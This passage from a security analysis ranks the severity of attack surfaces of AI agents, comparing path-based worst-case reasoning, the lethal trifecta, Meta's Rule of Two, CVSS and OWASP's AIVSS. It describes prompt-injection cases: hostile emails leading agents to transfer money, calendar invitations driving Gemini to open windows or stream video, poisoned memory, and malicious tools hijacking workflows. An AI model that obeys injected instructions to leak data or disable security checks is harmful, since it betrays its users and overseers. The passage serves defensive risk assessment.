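Email is three arrows from a calendar entry and five from a bank transfer, so PED = 3.

If the company removes the transfer tool, PED stays at 3, even though the worst result of a successful attack falls from stolen money to a fake meeting. If it removes the calendar tool instead, the attacker can still try to steal money, yet PED rises to 5, which looks like an improvement.

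Dehghantanha interprets a higher PED as more barriers to escalation, but this is only roughly true. Every arrow has a length of one unless the analyst decides otherwise, so the arrow from email to prompt, which stops nothing, counts as much as the arrow from a person's approval to the transfer. An engineer could also raise PED by drawing one stage as two. PED helps find the shortest route that a defender should block, but it is a better guide to likelihood than to severity.

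### Severity as the worst reachable action

The same graph can measure damage if the analyst looks at where the paths end. Let R(s) be the set of privileged actions that an attacker can reach from surface s. Then

severity(s) = max { damage(π) : π ∈ R(s) }

In the office agent, the severity of email is the damage from a fraudulent bank transfer, if the two checks can fail. Because severity is defined as the maximum damage, a company only has to put the damages in order, without measuring the gaps between them. This avoids the problem that reversed the order of the two file-transfer servers, and it lets the company rank surfaces before choosing a scoring formula.

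R(s) has to include combinations of actions. Reading a confidential file and sending a message to a stranger may each be harmless alone, but together they leak the file. R(s) also has to include actions in later sessions. An email that can change the agent's memory can reach everything the agent does when it next loads that memory.

Deciding which checks count as barriers is harder. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes an agent's reachable surface (all the data, actions and destinations it can reach) from its effective blast radius (the harm still possible after security controls are applied). It also defines the maximum completed effect as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is needed. The office agent's transfer is part of its reachable surface but not its maximum completed effect, because a person must approve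 the transfer first.

In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The repository contains an injected instruction to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The agent may propose these changes, but it has no authority to merge them, and the repository's rules block unsafe ones. Even if the injection misleads the model, it may only waste time.

If an agent has already read sensitive data, requiring human approval before it sends a message doesn't undo that. People may also approve requests without reading them. A careful analyst would therefore record two worst cases for each surface, one in which human approval works and one in which it fails.

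### When content surfaces have the same worst case

Under this definition, different surfaces that carry text can have the same severity. Suppose an agent puts all outside text into one prompt, lets the model call any tool at any time, and has no check that depends on where the text came from. An email and a web page then arrive at the same point in the graph and can reach the same actions, so they are equally severe. The same is true of retrieved documents, tool descriptions, tool outputs and memory entries.

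The argument assumes that the model might follow any instruction it reads. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise operators to assume this, and David C's worst-case rule relies on the same assumption. A model may resist instructions in web pages better than those in tool descriptions, but this affects the likelihood of an attack, not the worst damage it can do.

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that runs on users' own devices, comes close to meeting these conditions. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying autonomous agents, OpenClaw's model handles trusted instructions and outside content in the same security domain as the engine that runs its tools, and this engine has full system privileges. An instruction in a web page, email or document can lead the agent to leak private files, install software or change its own memory files so that the attack survives a restart.

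Content surfaces in such an agent still differ in how likely they are to be attacked, because anyone can send an email but only a server's operator can normally write its tool descriptions. They also differ in the number of victims. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, point out that one poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. An email to one employee usually affects one agent, while a poisoned page in the company handbook may affect hundreds, so the page can do far more total damage even when the worst case for each victim is the same.

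Attack surfaces also differ in how long a compromise lasts, but less than the inventory suggests. If a web page can get the agent to save a memory, that memory can affect the agent for as long as any other poisoned entry.

The argument fails when access to tools depends on whose text the model has read. Under the rule from Willison and Bista that David C recommends, an agent would lose its payment tool on opening a stranger's email, so an email could do less damage at worst than an employee's request. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ties authority to the task instead. Just before each tool call runs, the system checks it against permissions it derives from the user's authenticated request, which nothing the model writes can create or extend.

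When an agent's permissions come from the user's request, the damage an attack through the mailbox can do depends on the task. If an employee asks the agent to summarize the inbox, a hostile email can't start a payment, because the request didn't authorize one. If the employee asks it to pay an invoice, the agent has permission to make a payment, and the attacker may try to misuse that permission within its limits.

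Li and colleagues explain why approving a tool in advance is not enough. They describe two versions of a mail skill that have identical code but different instructions. One tells the model to fill in a fixed template, and the other tells it to copy a password into the message. Reviewing the code wouldn't reveal this difference, but a check just before the message is sent can examine its contents. In tests on eight benchmarks, their system had the lowest attack success rate outright in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. The version they tested could restore some calls that one of its checks had blocked, so it lacks the full guarantee they proved for a stricter version.

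Using separate prompts can also limit what an exploit reaches. One model with no tools can read incoming email and pass only a date or an amount to a second model that has tools. An attacker could still falsify the amount, but couldn't use the email to instruct the second model to take a different action, because the email's text never enters its prompt.

### When the attacker's code runs

Malicious text in a prompt can trigger only actions that the harness lets the model request, but hostile code has the rights of the process it runs in, which are often much broader. In a blog post on MCP, Goedecke compares connecting to a server with adding a third-party library to a program, and describes a search tool that also sends the user's login keys to an outsider. The model only calls the search tool, and the keys never enter its context, so even perfect resistance to injection would not prevent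 the theft.

How far the code can reach depends on where it runs.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can reach |
|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | Actions that the harness allows the model to request |
| Code on a remote MCP server | Data the agent sends there, plus anything that text returned to the prompt can reach |
| Code inside a sandbox | The files, secrets and network connections available in the sandbox |
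| Code running under the user's account | Files and keys the account can read, including ones that no tool offers to the model |
| Code inside the harness | The prompt, the tools, any credentials the harness holds, and the checks it performs |
| Code with administrator rights | The whole machine |

A compromised harness is especially severe because the attacker can bypass the harness's own checks. In the office agent, injected text has to get past the policy check, while code inside the harness might skip it and call the bank directly. An approval system run by the bank would still stop the transfer. Code-level compromise therefore reaches further than injection on most agents, but how much further depends on which checks and secrets are outside the compromised process.

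An unrestricted shell removes much of this difference. If the model can run any command under the user's account, a successful injection can run attacker code that reads everything the account can. A remote server may have a narrower reach than injected text, at least until it returns malicious text itself. "Supply chain" is too broad for a single severity level, because a package inside a tight sandbox and a package inside the harness have very different worst cases.

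A malicious tool can also get the model to include it in a workflow, where it can reach whatever data other tools supply, even if it has no sensitive permissions of its own. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studied tools that insert themselves into an agent's work in this way. One example offers to prepare the unusually formatted input that a video search tool requires. It does prepare the input, but it also lets its operator change what the user is searching for. The researchers tested 66 real tools from two popular frameworks for building agents and could hijack the workflow around at least 75% of them. Among those, the malicious tools could steal data in 72% of cases and falsify information in 68%, so each attack worked on slightly more than half of all the tools tested.

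### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Drawing a complete graph takes time, so security researchers have proposed quicker tests for whether an agent is open to severe damage. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can supply an instruction, have the agent read the data, and receive the result. The third capability is easy to overlook. Tools that make web requests provide it, and so do interfaces that load images or show clickable links.

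Willison notes that when researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, vendors usually blocked the route by which data left. A user who combines MCP tools from several sources has no vendor to do this. The user may add a mail reader and later a web tool, completing the trifecta without noticing.

The trifecta tests for only one outcome, data theft. An agent with no private data might still delete files or make purchases on a stranger's instructions, a gap that Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of the following properties in one session:

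- it can process untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. The name comes from a 2019 rule for Chromium, an open-source web browser project. Under that rule, as Willison (2025) describes it in *Chromium Docs*, code may combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

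Meta illustrates its rule with an assistant that manages a user's email. An attacker sends spam telling the assistant to collect private messages and forward them. Removing any one property from the assistant interrupts this attack, but an attacker still has something to try against each restricted version.

| Property removed | How the assistant changes | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
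| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Take over a trusted sender's account |
| Sensitive access | It works in a test environment without real data | Misuse whatever the test environment can reach |
| State change and outside communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Mislead the user, or hope for a careless approval |

An agent can also change configuration partway through. In Meta's example, it first searches the internet without sensitive access, then gains access to internal systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate. Malicious text from the search may still be in the prompt, but the agent can no longer send internal data out.

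Both tests have exceptions. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ariel Fogel, at Infosecurity Europe in June 2026, called them helpful for reducing blast radius but said researchers had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta still changed the label to "lower risk".

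Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule by defining "sensitive" very broadly. If the word covers everything an attacker could damage badly, then an agent without sensitive access can't do severe damage, by definition. But the developer still has to decide what counts as sensitive, and the rule fails if they get it wrong. For example, a developer might decide that a shopping agent lacks sensitive access because it has no access to personal files, and overlook that it can spend money.

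Untrustworthy input and sensitive access can also be enough for a damaging attack, even if the agent doesn't send or change anything. Suppose an agent reviews a company's security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can get text into the logs might persuade it to ignore a real break-in. That false answer may be the most damaging thing this agent can produce, although Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence results of injection.

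An agent with the remaining pair, sensitive access and the ability to act, is dangerous if it runs hostile code, which can happen without any untrusted text in the prompt. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege, the practice of giving each component only the access it needs. Having all three properties is a good reason to examine an agent first, but lacking the full set is weak evidence that its worst case is mild.

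### Does prompt injection have a severity of its own?

If severity depends on the actions an attacker can reach, prompt injection should have no severity apart from the permissions it exploits. Thacker (2025), who reports software flaws to companies for rewards, argues for nearly this position in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*. Thacker considers injection a delivery mechanism and estimates that in about 95% of cases the actual vulnerability is what the application lets the model do afterwards.

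Thacker describes a mail assistant with three faults, each of which lets a hostile email lead the assistant to leak a summary of the user's mail. In the first, the data leaves through an image that the interface loads, so the developer has to restrict images. In the second, it leaves in an outgoing message, so the developer has to require approval for outgoing mail. In the third, it leaves in a web request, so the developer has to stop the model from opening URLs it constructs itself. Some companies reject such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, and could therefore fix one fault and leave the other two.

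Brodt and colleagues also treat injection as the start of an attack, which they divide into seven stages. The second is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. Reconnaissance, persistence, remote control by the attacker and spread to other systems may follow before the attacker reaches the final objective. Attackers can skip or merge stages, and injection alone may be enough if the agent would normally carry out the requested action. At least 21 of the 36 studies and incidents they analyzed involved attacks that passed through four or more stages. They conclude that the damage depends on the application's permissions and connected tools.

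In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) replied to Thacker by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. Engineers call SQL injection a vulnerability because the database treats a user's data as a command, and Miessler argues that a language model has the same flaw. Miessler also worries that if the flaw is called unavoidable, engineers might stop looking for designs that remove it, such as signed instructions. In this view, prompt injection is still a vulnerability even if a company has to accept it to use the technology.

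The standard catalog of software weaknesses supports Miessler on classification. MITRE's *CWE-1427* lists the failure to neutralize input to a language model as a weakness in its own right, which analysts may assign to real vulnerabilities. But the entry, as reproduced in the GCVE database, describes the consequences as "entirely contextual", ranging from offensive output to an attacker running code on the machine. It therefore doesn't give the flaw a fixed severity.

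The disagreement is mostly about what to call the flaw and who should fix it. On severity, the strongest challenge is Thacker's own exception, the agent that reviews security logs. A company can't fix the problem by removing a tool, because it uses the agent for its judgment. A person could check every log entry, but then the agent would be useless. David C gives a milder example, a recruiting system that reads hidden text in an applicant's CV and approves the applicant for interview.

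The severity of a prompt injection depends on how much the company relies on the model's output as well as on the model's permissions to use tools. A missed alert, for example, is far more serious if nobody else is watching the network. An analyst should therefore list the model's decisions as privileged actions if people or other software will act on them without checking.

Prompt injection therefore connects many attack surfaces to many outcomes, so it doesn't need its own row in a severity ranking. Better resistance to injection can make attacks through every content surface less likely, but it leaves the worst case unchanged unless it blocks every injection. Removing a tool can lower the worst case only if nothing else within the attacker's reach can do equal damage.

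## Scoring severity by formula: CVSS and AIVSS

Ranking surfaces by the worst action an attacker can reach needs no arithmetic, but many security teams want a number because they already use scores to decide which software flaws to fix first. The standard is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, starts with a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do.

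### What a CVSS score measures

CVSS comes from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Version 4.0 dates from November 1, 2023, according to *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, a page of NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. To score a flaw, an analyst chooses values for eleven inputs, listed in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. Five describe how hard the attack is, and six describe the damage.

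| Input | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector: where the attacker has to be | Network, adjacent, local, physical |
| Attack complexity: whether the attacker has to get around defenses | Low, high |
| Attack requirements: whether special conditions have to hold | None, present |
| Privileges the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| Interaction by a user | None, passive, active |
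| Impact on the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity and availability | None, low or high for each |
| Impact on subsequent systems' confidentiality, integrity and availability | None, low or high for each |

An attacker harms confidentiality by reading data, integrity by changing it, and availability by stopping people from using the system. The vulnerable system is the one with the flaw. A subsequent system is anything else the attack harms, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* includes human safety in this category. Version 3 covered effects beyond the vulnerable system with a single input called Scope.

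The split matters a great deal for agents. Suppose a hostile email gets an office agent to send money to a thief. The agent is the vulnerable system, but its data may be intact and its software running normally after the attack, so an analyst who looked only at the agent could record almost no damage. The loss of integrity is in the bank account, which is a subsequent system.

OWASP therefore requires CVSS 4.0 as the starting point for AIVSS and tells analysts to judge the impact on subsequent systems by everything the agent can reach through its tools, its delegated tasks and its messages to other agents. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk assessment that used version 3.1, shows that the older version has no direct way to represent an attack that runs up the owner's bill or traps an agent in a loop. Analysts have to approximate such attacks with other inputs, and quite different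 attacks end up with similar values.

CVSS severity scores reflect more than damage. The official guide, in a copy published as CISO2CISO's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), stresses that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. But the base score still includes the five inputs about difficulty. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. In another, a hostile software library takes over the agent's machine. The six impact inputs are identical, yet the credentials case scores 8.7 and the library case 9.3. The only difference is that the attacker needs an ordinary user account in the credentials case but no account in the other.

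CVSS thus has the same problem as the ratio of damage to effort that Manadhata and colleagues proposed for mail servers. An analyst who wants to rank surfaces by damage can avoid this by using the same values for the five difficulty inputs on every surface and varying only the six impact inputs.

CVSS can also give very low scores to add-ons that are dangerous in an agent. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scored malicious skills for agents such as OpenClaw. The average CVSS score was 3.57 for skills that inject prompts, 2.30 for supply-chain attacks and 1.84 for skills that expose data. The language model acting as judge still marked the last two groups as suspicious. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that CVSS considers only fixed characteristics of the package, so it leaves out how easily an attacker can redirect a skill with instructions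 and how much more dangerous skills become in combination, for instance when one reads a file and another sends it away.

Some of that gap probably comes from the analyst's choices. An analyst who traces the stolen file to its destination can record the loss in CVSS. But CVSS has no inputs for how much freedom the agent has to chain actions together like this, and AIVSS tries to add them.

### How AIVSS works

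*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 of AIVSS to March 19, 2026. That version was still current in July, when *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026) reviewed it. To score an agent with AIVSS, an analyst first rates it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in sandboxes or on non-critical work | Acts alone on live or critical systems |
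| Tools | None, or tools that only read | Some writing, within narrow limits | Broad, powerful tools such as cloud accounts |
| Language | Accepts only structured input | Uses plain language for questions and searches | Plain language directly drives its plans and tools |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few signals, such as a location | Bases decisions on broad data about its surroundings |
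| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary within strict limits | Results vary widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Complete records of its decisions | Partial records | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between accounts | Takes on different roles as it runs |
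| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The analyst adds up the ten values and puts the sum into two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

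The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap the agent's abilities fill. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default because anyone can copy an attack written in ordinary language. The mitigation factor defaults to 1, the value for weak or absent defenses, and drops to 0.83 for partial defenses and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

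OWASP applies the formulas to one invented scenario for each of its ten main agent risks, with both defaults throughout. In the tool misuse scenario, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent on the internet, and the agent uses its code tools to infect internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9:

- uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52
- AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1 = 9.92, which rounds to 9.9

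In the goal manipulation scenario, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factor sum is 6.5:

- uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
- AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw in the second scenario is minor by itself, and the uplift accounts for most of its final score. In such cases, OWASP advises companies to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, because patching the flaw would hardly change the score.

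### The ten scores

Sorted by final score, the ten scenarios come out as follows.

| Risk | What happens in the scenario | CVSS | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | An attacker takes over the agent that directs all the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | Injected instructions lead an agent to infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
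| Access control violation | An agent reuses old administrator credentials | 8.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| Supply chain | A hostile library takes over the agent's machine | 9.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | One message causes errors in a series of agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | An attacker with a deepfaked identity extorts a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
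| Critical systems interaction | False data leads an agent to shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | An insider poisons a document store, and the agent leaks data | 5.8 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | A defect leaves gaps in the logs of many agents | 5.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | An assistant gives inaccurate answers | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

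AIVSS uses the usual CVSS bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. By CVSS alone, three of the ten scenarios are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while by AIVSS seven are Critical and three High. OWASP asks users to treat scores within one band as equivalent, so AIVSS sorts the ten scenarios into only two groups.

The uplift also barely changes the order, although OWASP warns that amplification can significantly reshuffle a CVSS ranking. Only cascading failures and identity impersonation change places, with cascading failures scoring slightly lower before the uplift and slightly higher after it.

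The rows don't correspond to attack surfaces either. Tool misuse is something an attacker achieves, the supply chain is a place where an attacker gets in, and untraceability is a weakness that helps an attacker escape notice. A company can't look up the severity of its mailbox or MCP servers in this table, so it would have to write and score a scenario for each surface.

Those scores would depend on how carefully the analyst traced damage into other systems. OWASP records no impact on subsequent systems in the supply-chain scenario. Yet it also says, in explaining the scenario's factors, that the attacker inherits the agent's full identity and may reach other agents built on the same framework. If the analyst marked all three subsequent-system impacts as high, every CVSS input would be at its worst value, which would raise the CVSS score to 10 and move the supply chain to the top of the table.

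The water scenario has the same problem. The agent cuts off a city's supply and starts automatic decontamination, but the three inputs for subsequent systems are all set to none. FIRST counts human safety as a subsequent system, so the loss of drinking water arguably belongs in those inputs.

### One method, two very different scores

Goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten and tool misuse nearly the highest, even though the attacker uses prompt injection in both scenarios. The cascading failures scenario also begins with an injected message. Goal manipulation scores lower because the assistant in that scenario has no tools that matter to the attack, and OWASP assumes that the worst it can do is give inaccurate answers and cause a minor leak.

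Re-scoring the scenario shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the same long conversation takes place with an agent as powerful as the one in the tool misuse scenario. Nine inputs change:

- In CVSS, attack complexity goes from high to low.
- The impact on the vulnerable system's confidentiality and integrity goes from low to high, and on its availability from none to high.
- The three impacts on subsequent systems go from none to high.
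- Among the AIVSS factors, autonomy goes from 0.5 to 1 and tools from 0 to 1.

The other eight factors stay as they were, as do the CVSS inputs for attack vector, attack requirements, privileges and user interaction.

| Version of the goal manipulation scenario | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| As OWASP scored it | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Only autonomy and tools changed | 2.1 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
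| Only the CVSS inputs changed | 9.4 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| All nine inputs changed | 9.4 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

With all nine changes, goal manipulation scores 9.9, the same as tool misuse. Most of the increase comes from the seven changed CVSS inputs. Six of them describe damage, but the seventh, attack complexity, describes how easy the attack is, so a little of the increase may be unrelated to severity.

OWASP's own description of the risk supports the higher score. OWASP warns that manipulating an agent's goals can lead to data theft, sabotage and critical operational failures. One of its examples is an email that gets an agent to search an inbox for sensitive information, send it to the attacker and delete the original message. The scored scenario is far milder, and the final table doesn't show this.

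The middle rows show that giving an agent powerful tools raises the score by only 1.1 points if the analyst forgets to update the CVSS inputs. Forgetting to update them when tools are removed is worse. If a company took every tool away from the agent in the tool misuse scenario and set all ten factors to 0, but left CVSS the same, the score would fall only from 9.9 to 9.4, even though an agent without tools couldn't infect anything. The analyst has to score the six CVSS impacts again whenever the permissions change, because they account for most of the effect that the tools factor appears to have.

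### How the factor sum compresses the scale

The formula also shrinks differences between flaws when the agent is powerful. Let k stand for the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. Without mitigation, the two formulas combine into one:

AIVSS = 10k + (1 − k) × CVSS

The score gap between two flaws in the same agent therefore shrinks to (1 − k) times its original size. With a factor sum of 9 and the default threat multiplier, k is 0.873, so a five-point gap becomes 0.127 × 5, or about 0.6 points.

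| Factor sum | Final score of a flaw with CVSS 4 | Final score of a flaw with CVSS 9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0.6 |

In the last row, a Medium flaw and a Critical flaw have both become Critical, so they count as equals under OWASP's rule about bands. Even the goal manipulation flaw, with a CVSS score of 2.1, would reach 9.0 in such an agent. These scores may be a reasonable warning about the agent as a whole, but they don't help in deciding which of its surfaces to protect first.

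If the ten factors describe the agent, they are the same for every surface of that agent, and so is k as long as the threat multiplier doesn't change. A company ranking a single agent's surfaces then gets the same order from AIVSS as from CVSS, but with the scores closer together.

The ranking can change if the analyst scores the factors separately for each surface. OWASP defines the values by what an agent can do, but its examples often score what the particular attack uses. The supply-chain scenario gets 0 for language because hostile code doesn't need natural language, although an agent of this kind would normally use it. Two careful analysts could therefore read the instructions differently and produce different rankings.

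Small disagreements like this can move a risk into another severity band. The goal manipulation scenario gets a 1 for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals. But the factor table defines a 1 as being able to change tools or control flow, or to write and run code. Changing prompts or settings gets a 0.5, which would lower the final score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the rating from High to Medium.

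All ten factors also have equal weight, so poor logging adds as much to the score as control of a cloud account. Few companies would consider the two equally damaging, although an attacker whom nobody can trace does have longer to work. Some abilities also count twice. In the tool misuse scenario, access to internal development tools raises the impact on subsequent systems and earns a full point under tools.

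### What mitigation does to the score

Because CVSS plus the uplift cannot exceed 10, the strongest mitigation caps every score at 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is Medium. Partial mitigation caps scores at 8.3, so nothing can be Critical. If all ten scenarios had the strongest mitigation, their scores would range from 4.7 to 6.7, all Medium.

The same reduction applies to any strong defense, whether it makes an attack less likely (an injection filter) or less damaging (a payment cap). A company that ranks by damage should therefore leave the mitigation factor at 1 and record a payment cap as a lower CVSS impact.

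Otherwise, a well-defended orchestrator that controls every other agent would score 6.7, lower than the 7.1 for an undefended assistant that gives inaccurate answers. That order might be right for expected loss, but it is clearly wrong for severity.

The threat multiplier also depends on likelihood, and it changes some scores more than others. If both flaws were purely theoretical, with a multiplier of 0.5, goal manipulation would fall from 7.1 to 4.7. Tool misuse would fall only from 9.9 to 9.7, because it had hardly any room for an uplift.

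### How far to trust the numbers

OWASP acknowledges several of these limits. It describes AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning that a higher score indicates a worse problem but the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. Going from 5 to 6 need not add as much harm as going from 9 to 10. Users should not average the scores, and they should rely on the band rather than the decimal. OWASP also cautions against comparing AIVSS scores directly with CVSS scores, even though the bands have the same names and cutoffs.

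The caveat should also apply to the formula's inputs. The formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the result by the sum of ten ratings. Both steps make sense only if the distances between values are meaningful. If the difference between ratings of 0.5 and 1 has no fixed size, the sum of ten such ratings has the same problem.

No measurements yet support the minimum mitigation factor of 0.67. OWASP calls it a provisional value that the designers agreed on because they believed no defense could remove all the risk from an agent. They plan to adjust it as companies report how well their defenses work.

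The formula has already changed once, with large effects. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, came out in August but used the earlier version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the factor sum. One flaw had a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 5, and its final score was 6.7, so taking the agent into account made the flaw look less serious. Version 0.8 gives 9.4 with the same factor sum, which moves the flaw from Medium to Critical. The comparison is approximate because the lists of factors differ slightly between the versions, but the gap is wide enough that an AIVSS score is hardly usable without its version number.

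Westcott doubts that most companies could use AIVSS. An analyst must know the agent's design in detail and re-score its flaws whenever a change affects the risk. OpenAI's Codex had 555 releases between January 1 and mid-July 2026. If only 3% of them affected the risk, a company would have had to re-score each flaw at least 15 times. Westcott's employer, Spektion, sells software that monitors programs as they run, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but AIVSS is still burdensome to use.

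Westcott's other objection is that AIVSS can't be used without a published vulnerability that already has a CVSS score. This objection is weaker because OWASP scores invented scenarios by choosing the CVSS inputs itself, and a company could do the same for its own agent.

OWASP is also working on a version without arithmetic, for use alongside the scores. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, has published a draft in which analysts follow a decision table and choose an impact level from written descriptions. The highest level covers a compromise that threatens the organization's survival, public safety or critical infrastructure. These descriptions are coarse, but a manager can more easily check whether one fits than whether a score of 9.4 is right.

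### Rating impact and likelihood separately

An analyst can also assess damage and likelihood separately and combine them only in the last step. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) did this for Google's Gemini assistants in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, adapting a method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. In most of their attacks, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation or an email with instructions hidden in its title. When the victim asks the assistant about upcoming meetings or recent messages, the assistant reads the title and may follow the instructions.

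They rated each attack's impact on money, daily operations, safety and privacy as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical. For example, a loss under $100 is minor and one above $10,000 is critical. Learning a person's approximate location is moderate, while stealing their emails or watching them on live video is critical. The attack's overall impact is the highest of the four ratings, so this step avoids doing arithmetic on ordinal scores.

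Likelihood is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The ratings cover equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and the victim's involvement. A typical attack needed a laptop, a computer science graduate's skills, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. Its ratings were 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2. They average 2.5, and an average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The ratings measure how practical an attack is and don't account for how often anyone tries it.

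A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a risk level. Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain if the developer added a set of defenses, such as asking the user to confirm certain actions.

| Outcome of the attack | Impact | Risk before defenses | Estimated risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening the windows at home, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Critical | Medium |
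| Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing details of meetings | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive messages, turning on a boiler or lights, locating the user | Moderate | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, starting a download | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats had a high to critical risk, although their list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. They rated thirteen of the fourteen "very likely". The exception was phishing, rated "likely", which works only if the victim hands over information. Since likelihood hardly varied, the ranking depended almost entirely on impact.

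The results support the view that prompt injection has no severity of its own. Using only calendar invitations, the researchers deleted an event, turned on a boiler, stole meeting titles and opened an apartment's windows. The damage ranged from minor to critical, although the attacker's way in stayed the same.

The method also treats defenses better than AIVSS does. The defenses lower the likelihood to "unlikely" and reduce the risk, but the impact rating is unchanged, so readers can still see that a successful attack would expose the user's emails. In AIVSS, the mitigation factor lowers the single reported score, and readers can't see the original severity unless the analyst also publishes the inputs.

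The estimate of the remaining risk is sensitive to its assumptions, however. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker would now need expert skills, a cluster of specialized processors, inside knowledge of the defenses and several months. These assumptions give an average of 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If the attacker could prepare in under a month, the average would be 1.33, and the attacks with critical impact would again be rated high risk. Google told the researchers that it had added several defenses and checked them in extensive internal tests, but the ratings are based on the researchers' judgment about attackers, not on those tests.

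These ratings also depend on which factors the method includes. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored one set of threats to language model systems with CVSS 3.1 and with an older OWASP method that multiplies likelihood by impact. The OWASP ratings were mostly higher, with six threats rated Critical compared with none under CVSS. Unlike CVSS 3.1, the OWASP method includes the attacker's motive and whether investigators could trace the attack. ItLeaves out whether a user has to do something for the attack to succeed, which CVSS includes.

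Separating the two ratings doesn't protect against a badly chosen scenario either. The only attack on long-term memory in the Gemini assessment has the lowest risk of all fourteen. Nassi and colleagues considered only one outcome for it, disinformation. They rate its impact as minor in their text and negligible in their summary table. In a later session, though, the user may ask the assistant to open the mail or control the house. If the stored instruction could then trigger the same actions as a hostile invitation, its worst case would be critical too.

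## How experts and vendors rank the dangers

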